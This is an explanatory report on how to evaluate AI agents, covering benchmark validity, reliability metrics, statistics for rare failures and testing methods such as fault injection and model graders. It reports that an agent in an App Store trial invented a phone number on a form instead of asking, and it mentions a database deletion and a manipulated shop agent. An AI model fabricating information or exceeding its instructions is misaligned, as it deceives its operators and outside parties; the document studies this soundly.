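The stricter grading and larger tasks lowered every score and widened the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 led both versions, with 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0 at its launch in October. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, so the gap between the two grew from 10 points to 28. The model SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth among the eight models listed.

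FrontierCode 2.0 has better construct validity than SWE-bench Verified as a measure of whether an agent's code is fit to merge. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch the project adopted, which should also make a memorised patch less useful. However, solutions earn partial credit, so a score of 45.5% does not mean that a maintainer would merge 45.5% of the patches. Cognition has a commercial interest in coding agents, and an outside assessment, Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, labels the previous version "Not enough info". The criteria apply only to the finished code, so an agent that deleted a colleague's files while producing a clean patch could still get full marks.

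### What an average leaves out

Even a perfectly scored benchmark usually reports one average, and, as with Gray Swan's cheating rates, the same average can describe very different agents. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. The first has a success rate of 0.8 on every task. The chance that five independent runs of a task all succeed is then $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. The other agent always succeeds on half the tasks and has a rate of 0.6 on the rest. Its chance of five successes on a randomly chosen task is

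$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.0^5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6^5) \approx 0.54$$

For a given average success rate, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds five times out of five is lowest when every task has the same rate, and any spread between tasks raises it. At the extreme, the share is 80% for an agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. The shop would much prefer this agent, because once it knew which orders caused trouble, it could send them to a person. With an agent that fails one time in five on everything, it would have to check every order.

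Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn this difference into a measure called outcome consistency. A tester runs each task several times and records the share of successes, $\hat p_t$ for task $t$. The task then contributes

$$c_t = (2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

and outcome consistency is the average of these contributions over all the tasks. A task contributes 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. The table applies the formula to the true success rates of the three agents.

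| Agent | Average success | All of five runs succeed | At least one of five succeeds | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.8 on every task | 0.80 | 0.33 | over 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Rate 1.0 on half, 0.6 on half | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Rate 1.0 on 80%, 0 on 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

An agent that fails every time also has perfect consistency, so the measure means little without the success rate beside it.

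### Twelve measures of reliability

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues propose across four dimensions. They took the dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to specify more than a system's average performance. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
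| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use each kind of action about equally often |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal success |
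| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when field names or data formats change |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio when testers reword the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether an agent that states 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | One minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome |
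| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which means assigning higher confidence to successes than to failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which tasks to check.

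Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score but exclude safety, so that good results elsewhere cannot hide a rare disaster. But their safety score is also a kind of average, because it equals one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its expected severity. An agent that commits the most serious kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. An agent that commits the mildest kind, which has a quarter of the weight, in 4% of tasks gets the same score, though few operators would consider the two equally safe.

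The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web research and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the requests, altered data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2.

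Success rates rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, even though the testers turned off deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

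Measured outcome consistency was low, and even that figure is a little too high because each task was run only five times. A task with a true success rate of one half should contribute 0 to outcome consistency. With five runs it contributes 0.2 on average, because the observed success rate can never be exactly one half and chance often pushes it further away.

Calibration improved in recent models, and the newest ones broke fewer rules. Discrimination, a model's ability to tell which of its answers are wrong, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is relevant to anyone deploying an agent that handles payments.

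Most models handled tool failures and format changes well but had more trouble with rewording. The high fault-tolerance scores apply only to the faults the testers injected. Li's strongest models would have scored as robust on a benchmark whose only fault was a lost confirmation, although they often duplicated requests that were still in transit.

Scoring errors in the underlying benchmark also affect the twelve metrics. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Calibration was noticeably better on those 26 than on all 50.

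The study has a narrow base of two benchmarks, with one harness for each and an AI judge for safety, and developers have released stronger models since. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that measurements like these could have exposed the weakness behind the Replit database deletion before release. But they argue this in hindsight and did not test Replit's agent, and a test would have caught the problem only if it had included a live database and an order not to touch it. There is better support for their general finding that a rising success rate does not by itself make an agent's next run much easier to predict.

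### The case for fixed benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful, and their critics do not claim otherwise. When every agent faces the same tasks under the same conditions, a difference in scores has fewer possible explanations. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the real-world trials they favour cannot rank models cleanly, because one agent's results may vary more between two runs than the results of two different agents do. Other groups can also repeat a benchmark to check the result, which is hard to do with a trial on the live internet.

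Fixed tasks are particularly good for detecting changes. Suppose the shop keeps 200 test orders and runs them before and after replacing the model in its payment agent. Passes fall from 190 to 181 because 12 orders that used to pass now fail and 3 that used to fail now pass. If the new model were no better or worse, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time. An order that fails under both models because its check is faulty doesn't affect the comparison. Somebody can read the 15 records that changed in an afternoon. The shop can conclude that the new model probably handles these orders worse, without assuming that 181 out of 200 is its success rate with real customers.

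Contamination does not cancel out in this way, because the new model's training data may include material that the old model's did not. A private set of orders reduces that risk. Kapoor and colleagues add that a benchmark can still be useful for measuring cost and reliability when leading models score near the maximum.

### Benchmarks that change during the task

Several researchers have tried to fix benchmarks by making their environments less static. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 24 invented tasks, such as rebooking a disrupted train journey or matching invoices to purchase orders, for a total of 1,080 runs. In the ordinary condition, where the agent has the correct information from the start, the two best models completed 22 of the 24 tasks and three models completed none.

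In another condition, one piece of information is out of date, and a correction arrives when the agent first uses it. The correct final result is the same as before. Of 360 model-task pairings, 52 went from success to failure and 20 from failure to success. Zhu and colleagues ran each pairing only once per condition, so some of these changes must be ordinary variation between runs. But variation alone would produce similar numbers of changes in both directions, so the correction probably caused some failures.

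The remaining condition resembles the payment agent's problem. It uses the 12 tasks in which the agent has to make a change, such as a booking. The first attempt returns a reply that leaves it unclear whether the change took effect.

| Condition, on the 12 tasks | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| Clear reply | 70 of 180 (39%) |
| Unclear reply, change took effect | 67 of 180 (37%) |
| Unclear reply, change did not take effect | 14 of 180 (8%) |

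Agents did almost as well as usual when the change had taken effect, but apparently not because they had found out that it had. In 235 of the 310 runs with the unclear reply, the agent succeeded neither in looking up the result nor in trying again. An agent that carries on regardless will be right whenever the change has worked, so on a benchmark that included only that case, agents would have seemed to cope with uncertainty that most of them had ignored. Zhu and colleagues describe this breakdown as exploratory, but the difference between 37% and 8% is too large to dismiss.

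This improves construct validity, because testing the same task under both hidden outcomes can distinguish an agent that checks from one that gets lucky. An average over static tasks can't do that. The test doesn't address consistency, since Zhu and colleagues never repeated a run under identical conditions. The environment also changes only in the two ways its designers chose, so an agent could learn to handle late corrections and unclear replies and still fail when, say, another agent edits the same booking.

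Rabanser and colleagues want benchmarks that generate new variations automatically, by renaming fields or injecting faults at adjustable rates. That would make answers harder to memorise, but scores could no longer be comparable, because a model tested in May would face different tasks from one tested in November. Dong and colleagues suggest variations that testers can replay exactly, so that two agents can face the same ones. Developers would have to rerun their older models whenever the set of variations changed.

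No benchmark of this kind shows how often each condition will occur in deployment. If 2% of a company's operations returned an unclear reply, half of them after a change that did not take effect, the average completion rates in the table imply that agents would complete 38.6% of tasks, compared with 39% when all replies are clear. If 40% of replies were unclear, with the same even split, agents would complete 32%. Both calculations use the same benchmark results, and the company has to get the share of unclear replies from its own records.

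## What does a working prototype or a pilot run prove?

A prototype is a working version of a system, built to show that a design can succeed. A pilot is a limited trial in real use. Either can test an agent with the live websites and real customers that benchmarks leave out, but usually for only a few runs. A few runs can show that a system can succeed, but they are weak evidence that it usually succeeds and even weaker evidence that it rarely fails badly.

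One successful run proves that success is possible under the conditions of that run. But by the usual 95% standard, it rules out only success rates below 5%, because an agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first. It proves even less if the builders tried several times and showed the best result. An agent with a success rate of 20% will succeed at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time.

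*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends running each agent several times and reporting three figures: the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, the average success rate, and the chance that all k succeed. The first measures whether the agent can succeed, and the other two measure how reliably it succeeds. None of them measures how bad the failures are, because a failed run that deletes a customer's records counts the same as one that stops and asks for help.

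### The iPhone app experiment

Kapoor and colleagues documented in unusual detail a trial in which they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent used the model Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness called OpenClaw, and had a virtual Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account. The researchers were less interested in the code than in the other steps needed to publish the app, such as security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review.

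In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in the forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000, including $25 for development and submission. Nearly all the rest went on checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent reorganised these checks without being asked and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

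People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these to Apple's rules, their own requirement that a person approve the release, and a crash of OpenClaw. They consider only the other one avoidable. The agent could not find login details it already had, but after a team member prompted it, it found a stored key and carried on. They acknowledge that excusing the crash was a judgement call. Excusing it makes sense when measuring what the model can do, but a company relying on the whole system would have to count it as a failure.

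More worryingly, when Apple's form required a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking for it. Apple approved the app, and the researchers discovered the invention only when they read the logs after the run. They suspect their instructions encouraged it, because they had told the agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. The published app also had a sound switch that did nothing.

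The experiment shows that an agent can get an app into the App Store with very little help. It doesn't show that agents usually manage this, since there was only one full run and the two rehearsals before it stopped short of submission. The agent also failed badly in that run by giving Apple false information, but one such failure in one run is compatible with almost any rate above 5%.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They write that a success under favourable conditions reveals little about a typical attempt, and that other groups cannot repeat such a trial exactly. Human help makes it hard to tell what the agent achieved by itself. Reviewers need expertise to judge the result, and can miss things in logs that may run to hundreds of millions of tokens. The internet also changes, so an agent attempting the same task a year later might find a published account of how the first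 one did it. Apple raised no objections in this trial, so it did not show how the agent would respond to a rejection.

Kapoor and colleagues want early warning from such trials, and one success is still enough for that. What an agent can do today with a careful setup may soon be easy for anyone, including people who want to flood the App Store with spam. The setup took about eight hours of work and $50, and a spammer would have to do it only once. Kapoor and colleagues therefore told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them. Reading the logs can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. A benchmark that checked only whether Apple approved the app would have counted the run as a success and missed the invented phone number.

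### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose that each run fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ runs all pass without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is a close approximation of the natural logarithm of 20. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials of more than 30 patients in which nobody suffered a suspected side effect. The bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower.

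| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1 in 100 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 |

The last three rows come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). Twenty clean runs, which may look impressive in a demonstration, are compatible with a failure rate of one in seven. Accepting less confidence reduces the number of runs needed only a little. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same formula to learned control policies, finds that 45 clean runs support an upper limit of 5% on the failure rate at 90% confidence, compared with 59 runs at 95%.

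The shop offered 10,000 clean test payments as evidence that fewer than one customer in 10,000 would be charged twice. That was therefore too few payments, even if its test network had matched the live one perfectly, because they only support a limit of 3 in 10,000. To support its claim, the shop would need about 30,000 clean payments, or about 47,000 payments if one was a duplicate. It might also reject an agent that meets the limit. An agent that double-charges one customer in 20,000 would get through the required 29,956 payments without a duplicate only 22% of the time.

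Test payments are cheap, so the shop could probably afford this. Repeating the app experiment 30,000 times at $1,000 each would cost $30 million.

A clean record is still strong evidence when the failure in question is fairly common. Kaur calculates how well 520 trials without a failure, the size of one widely used safety benchmark, distinguish between two systems when one fails half as often as the other. Such a record is nearly 14 times as likely from a system that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1% of the time. It is only 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps to tell those two systems apart.

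### Fatal crashes and aircraft software

For the rarest failures, a pilot would need an impractical number of runs. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

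That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no fatal crashes. If the cars kill people 20% less often than human drivers do, demonstrating the improvement would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. A fleet of 5,000 cars could cover the original 275 million miles in three months, but a company with that many cars on public roads has in effect already released them.

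Injuries are much more frequent than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles, which the 100 cars would drive in two months, would be enough to show that their injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A pilot that provides good evidence about injuries can therefore be almost useless as evidence about deaths.

In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of about 114 years to see one failure.

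Engineers had hoped to avoid this problem by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data on a program from which testers had removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each independently gave a wrong answer once in 1,000 times, two would be wrong together about three times in a million. But Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at the level of reliability required. The same problem affects groups of AI agents. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) cite recent experiments in which agents based on the same model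 tended to fail together.

The argument applies to systems that need extreme reliability and that testers evaluate without examining how they work inside. It is much weaker for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. By Butler and Finelli's own figures, testers could establish in about 16 months that a system meets the one-in-a-billion standard if it handles one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. Many agents do separate jobs that testers can run faster than in real life, and their owners can often tolerate far more than one failure in a billion.

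Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers also need other methods, including simulation and mathematical modelling, but they still recommend pilots before widespread use. One reason is that a small pilot quickly exposes common problems. If the shop's live network loses 2% of confirmations, a pilot of 1,000 real payments will produce about 20 double charges, and the chance of seeing none is about two in a billion. The pilot would also give the shop a usable estimate of the loss rate.

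### When runs are not independent or representative

Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but points out that their calculation assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. The formula also assumes that runs are independent. When these assumptions fail, the true failure rate may be well above 3/n.

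Test runs are often variations on a few scenarios, and an agent that handles one variation will probably handle the next. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. If testers make $m$ variations of each scenario, and results within a scenario have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 25 variations and a correlation of even 0.1, 30,000 runs give about as much information as 8,800 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,900. Kaur describes the correction as a rough approximation. In the extreme case, every run shares a condition. The shop's test payments all went through one network, so together they count as a single observation of how the agent copes with different networks.

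Hidden common causes can be even more misleading when a disaster takes several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, where failure is the reassuring result. It describes a two-step task in which one hidden factor determines whether both steps succeed. If the factor is present in 1% of cases, separate tests will find that each step succeeds 1% of the time. Multiplying these rates suggests that the agent will complete the task once in 10,000 attempts, when it will actually do so once in 100.

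The same record of failures can support very different claims, depending on how many attempts the agent gets in deployment and what it keeps after a failure. Suppose an agent fails all ten tries at each of a task's four steps. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, this record is enough to conclude that its chance of completing the whole task stays below 1% over as many as 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that conclusion for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that a step is no easier in deployment than from the starting point the testers prepared, and the test does not check this assumption.

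Builders also choose the conditions of a trial, usually ones in which the system has a fair chance of succeeding. All of a system's failures might occur in a situation that is rare in the tests but common in deployment. As Kaur points out, a test record without failures then places no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless something links the two sets of conditions. Pan and colleagues therefore hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence for the exact configuration in use.

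The definition of failure matters because a record can look clean if nobody searched it properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading a report of no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a test's checks catch only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

Finally, the environment may react to the system. In a trial that Kapoor and colleagues describe, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop, and people manipulated it into giving away stock. A customer who discovers such a trick can repeat it and tell others, so the failure rate rises with use. Butler and Finelli note that a changing failure rate requires more testing, because testers must estimate it separately for each period. Apple might also change its review process if agents began submitting thousands of apps, and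 later submissions would face a different test from the one in the experiment.

### Validation in research on self-adaptive software

Researchers working on self-adaptive software faced these problems long before language-model agents existed. Such software changes its own structure or behaviour while it runs so that it keeps meeting its goals when conditions change. For example, a web service might add servers when traffic rises. One part of the software, the managing system, monitors and adjusts another, the managed system.

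*How do we Evaluate Self-adaptive Software Systems?* (Gerostathopoulos, Vogel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 126 full papers published from 2011 to 2020 at SEAMS, the field's main conference. Of these, 82 included at least one experiment comparing different configurations, and the review classified the managed system in each.

| Managed system | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated or emulated system | 32 | 39% |
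| Model, such as a set of queues standing for servers | 21 | 26% |
| Real implementation | 21 | 26% |
| Application that has had real users | 8 | 10% |

About two thirds of the studies had no real managed system. Eight applications had real users, but not necessarily during the experiment. The 82 studies contained 140 experiments, of which 99 used invented data to represent users or surroundings and only 13 used real-world data. When researchers included something uncertain, such as an obstacle in a robot's path, they most often chose its values in advance. Only 19 experiments used a statistical test, and 31 of the 82 studies discussed possible weaknesses in their evidence.

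Simulated servers are a reasonable way to compare two methods of adding capacity. Gerostathopoulos and colleagues reviewed a decade of studies from one conference, ending in 2020, and found that the share making such comparisons rose from about half to over 90%. But when researchers choose both the system and its surroundings, good results mainly show that a design can work. Studies published since the review may be stronger.

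Sharing realistic example systems could help, because a design would then have to work in settings its builders had not chosen. According to *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (2022), researchers had built about 30 such examples in the previous decade, but relatively few teams used examples made by others. *On the Need for Artifacts to Support Research on Self-Adaptation* (2023) rated the industrial relevance of seven recent examples, including a convoy of LEGO cars and a simulated data-backup network. Only one received a positive rating for its handling of real-world data.

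## How can tests be written when correct behaviour cannot be listed in advance?

Counting failures requires a way to recognise one. Programmers often decide what counts as a failure before they write any code. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a test that gives an input and the expected output, checks that it fails, and then writes just enough code to make it pass. The tests stay with the program, so anyone who changes it later can check that the old behaviour still holds.

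The method needs inputs that the programmer can choose. Nobody can try every input, so the behaviour must also fall into classes that one or two examples can represent. The method also needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is correct. A function that calculates sales tax meets all three conditions because the programmer can feed it any price, group prices by tax band and work out the right answer by hand. An agent that deals with customers, tools and other agents may meet none of them.

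### What established tests take for granted

For their military review, published in August 2026, Richard and colleagues took their 240 practices from 26 documents, counting a practice only if the source made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test, and found eight assumptions in total. Three concern whether anyone can specify the system in advance, and the rest concern its stability, the way its parts combine and human supervision.

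Established methods assume that behaviour is bounded and divides into classes. Richard and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by imagining a system that recommends where to send military units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other moves the unit that is screening the main force, an hour before the main force commits, and leaves that force exposed when it is most vulnerable. A tester who sorts proposals by type will put both in the class "unit reassignment" and may sample only the harmless one.

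A finer class, such as "moves that leave a force unscreened", would separate them, but someone has to think of it first. Testing the payment agent raises the same problem, because "retry after silence" looks like a single class but contains both safe and harmful retries.

Testers also cannot specify every input to an agent that searches for information, because the agent chooses some of them during the run. The text it retrieves may contain instructions that it then follows, and checking the text's format does not make it safe. Searching makes results harder to interpret, too. If a tester simulates bad weather and the agent responds by consulting different sources, a change in its decisions may come from the weather or from the sources.

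The remaining assumption is that the system connects to a fixed set of tools, databases and other systems, but many agents can acquire new tools or delegate to new agents after testing. In another of the review's scenarios, an allied country connects its own system to a shared one and brings its own rules of engagement, so the list of connections that testers certified is immediately out of date.

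Richard and colleagues conclude that testers should define classes of permissible trajectories instead of listing correct outputs. Several techniques do this, each with a different kind of oracle.

### Properties of every trajectory

A tester who cannot list all the good trajectories can often state something that must be true of each of them. For the payment agent, let $n_x(t)$ be the number of charges that the payment service's ledger has recorded for order $x$ by time $t$, without subtracting refunds. The rule against double charging becomes

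$$n_x(t) \le 1 \quad \text{for every order } x \text{ and every time } t$$

If the customer cancels order $x$ at time $k_x$, the rule against charging for cancelled orders is

$$n_x(t) = n_x(k_x) \quad \text{for every } t > k_x$$

The shop also wants the agent to ask for help when it remains uncertain. "The agent eventually escalates" doesn't work as a test, because no finite run can prove it false. A testable version is that after three consecutive attempts on an order without a confirmation, the agent's next action on that order must be to pass it to a person.

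An agent that does nothing satisfies all three rules, so the shop needs a fourth requiring every uncancelled order to have either a charge or an escalation by the end of the run.

A program can check these properties on any trajectory, even one that nobody foresaw, provided that the log records the relevant events. The properties don't cover harms that nobody wrote down, such as charging the wrong amount. The program can also miss a double charge. If the software gives each retry a new order number, the ledger will show one charge per order while the customer pays twice. If the agent sends a charge just before a cancellation and it reaches the ledger just after, the program will report a violation that the agent had no way to avoid. The shop has to decide whether to count such cases as violations.

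### Losing a confirmation on purpose

Besides stating properties, the tester has to create situations in which an agent might break them. The table applies the three rules to the payment agent from earlier, which retries when it receives no reply, without first checking the ledger or the order. The payment service does not recognise repeated requests.

| What happens during the run | At most one charge | No charge after cancellation | Escalation after three silences |
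|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | Pass | Pass | Never triggered |
| One request is lost before it reaches the service | Pass | Pass | Never triggered |
| One confirmation is lost after a successful charge | **Fail** | Pass | Never triggered |
| One request is lost, and the customer cancels before the retry | Pass | **Fail** | Never triggered |
| Every request is lost for an hour | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |

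The shop could run 10,000 orders through all the other rows and never see a double charge. In the row with the lost request, retrying even looks like good behaviour. Tests find the fault only if someone thinks to drop a confirmation after the charge has gone through, or if the test network happens to drop one. Tests in which an "if" rule's condition never arises should also have their own label, "never triggered", because a program that checks the rule will usually report them as passes.

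Fault injection deliberately introduces communication faults so that testers can repeat them. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many such faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) shows how much a test's result depends on the choice of action and oracle. Xu replayed recorded model responses through software that carried out their tool calls, then dropped or delayed the reply after an action had taken effect. Three simple versions of the software each repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. The other 34 trials all used an action that the receiving system accepts only once, because it first checks the case's current state. A tester who tried only that action would have concluded that retrying was safe.

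A version with idempotency keys and a record of pending actions never duplicated an action. But when Xu turned off the step that checks what happened after a failure, in all 199 trials with a result the software could not tell whether the action had taken effect. A test that counted only duplicates would have passed this version. The full version, which did check, duplicated nothing and resolved every case, but ran at about a seventh of the simplest version's speed. Xu replayed fixed responses, so these results describe the software around the model, not the model's choices.

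Fault injection misses any fault that is not on the tester's list. One way to build the list is to study past incidents. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) does this with 1,774 repositories of software that connects agents to tools, and distinguishes permanent faults from temporary or intermittent ones. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) adds faults in which a tool returns a wrong but plausible answer and raises no error. For example, a payment agent that checks the ledger before charging would still charge twice if the ledger wrongly returned "no charge found".

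The injected situation may also be impossible in reality, in which case the test fails an agent for mishandling something it will never meet.

### Comparing related runs

Testers who don't know the correct result of a run may still know how the results of two runs should be related, and metamorphic testing checks that relation. In an example from *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a program labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative, and replacing a word with a synonym should leave the label unchanged. Testers can run a great many of these tests because no one has to supply the correct labels. Cho and Ruberto (2026), in *LLMORPH*, used 36 such relations to run more than 561,000 tests on three older language models.

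Tests of agents should usually compare end states. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) pairs task descriptions that should have the same effect, such as the same meeting in a calendar, and ignores differences in the agent's steps or the wording of its reply. Steps can vary without affecting accuracy. In *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking*, Moshkovich, Mulian and colleagues (2025) ran an agent-based calculator five times on each of 50 problems. Its paths varied widely between identical runs, but its accuracy on plain mathematical expressions did not vary at all, so a test that required matching paths would have raised constant false alarms.

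End states can differ by chance too. Suppose an agent succeeds on a task 80% of the time, however the request is worded. The probability that one of two independent runs succeeds and the other fails is then $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. A tester who runs each of two wordings once will wrongly attribute a difference to the wording in about a third of cases. The tester needs to run each wording several times and compare how often results differ between wordings with how often they differ between repeats of the same wording.

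The shop could shuffle its list of customers and require the same charges in the ledger. This would expose an agent that loses its place in a long list, but not one that charges everyone twice, because both ledgers would contain the same error. The method works better when combined with fault injection. A run in which one confirmation is lost should leave the same ledger as a run in which none is. The expected relation between runs can also be wrong. For example, replacing a word with a synonym may change the meaning of a request, in which case the agent is right to respond differently.

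### Covering combinations

Some failures occur only when two conditions coincide, such as a lost request and a cancellation. Suppose tests of the shop vary four things, each with three possible values: what happens to the confirmation, when the customer cancels, how the customer pays and how busy the service is. There are $3^4 = 81$ combinations, but nine well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values. The number of tests saved grows quickly as conditions are added, so this method makes sense when each run is expensive.

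The same nine tests cover only a third of the possible triples, so they will probably miss a failure that requires a lost confirmation, a late cancellation and a busy service. Combinatorial testing needs few tests because it assumes that most failures involve only a few interacting conditions, and Richard and colleagues point out that nobody has validated this assumption for agents. The method also combines only the values that testers have listed, so if "lost after a successful charge" is not listed as a value for the confirmation, no test will include it. It does not supply an oracle either, so each run still needs one of the other checks.

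### Milestones and forbidden states

For longer tasks, testers can specify points that any good trajectory must pass through and states it must never enter, and leave the rest of the route open. A payment might have to pass through "order still valid", "charge sent" and "outcome known". The agent could learn the outcome from a confirmation, the ledger or a person.

Writing milestones by hand is slow. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model draft several plans for a task and keeps the milestones that appear in a majority of the valid ones. During the run, the system compares the agent's actions with the resulting milestone graph and scores each stage. It can stop an agent that attempts a forbidden action, keeps scoring badly or makes no progress.

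They tested four models on two benchmarks. By their own measure, scoring each trajectory in stages separated the models more clearly than judging it as a whole, by 85% on a tool-use benchmark and by more on a coding benchmark. Stopping early saved 17.74% and 8.40% of the steps.

A wider spread of scores is not necessarily more accurate, though. On the coding benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked last of the four when the evaluator judged whole trajectories and second when it judged stages. The comparison alone cannot establish which ranking is right.

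The majority vote can drop milestones that guard against rare dangers. If only two of five plans include "check the ledger before retrying", an agent that skips this check isn't penalised. An agent is also penalised for finding another valid route if it misses a milestone that most plans share but that isn't really necessary. Under the rule about progress, an agent that sensibly keeps checking for a late confirmation may look stuck.

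### Models as graders

Programs cannot easily check whether an agent explained a delay honestly or escalated an order for a good reason. Testers often give such questions to a language model, along with a written rubric and the record of the run. This covers far more behaviour than hand-written rules do, but nobody can deduce the grading model's behaviour either.

*Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) lists known biases of model graders, which may favour an answer because of its position, length or resemblance to their own output. Richard and colleagues cite the first benchmark of graders with expert labels, in which no grader did well on every type of task. They also cite evidence that verdicts changed when testers reworded a rubric without changing its meaning. In another experiment they cite, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the graders' false-positive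 rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider model graders better suited to exploring and sorting runs than to certifying a system.

Even a fairly accurate grader gives a poor estimate of how often a rare failure occurs. Suppose an agent misleads the customer in 1% of 10,000 conversations, and a grader catches 90% of these cases but also flags 5% of the honest conversations. It will flag 90 misleading conversations and 495 honest ones. The apparent failure rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the flags are correct. People can review the 585 flagged conversations to remove the false alarms, but this will not find the ten misleading conversations that the grader missed.

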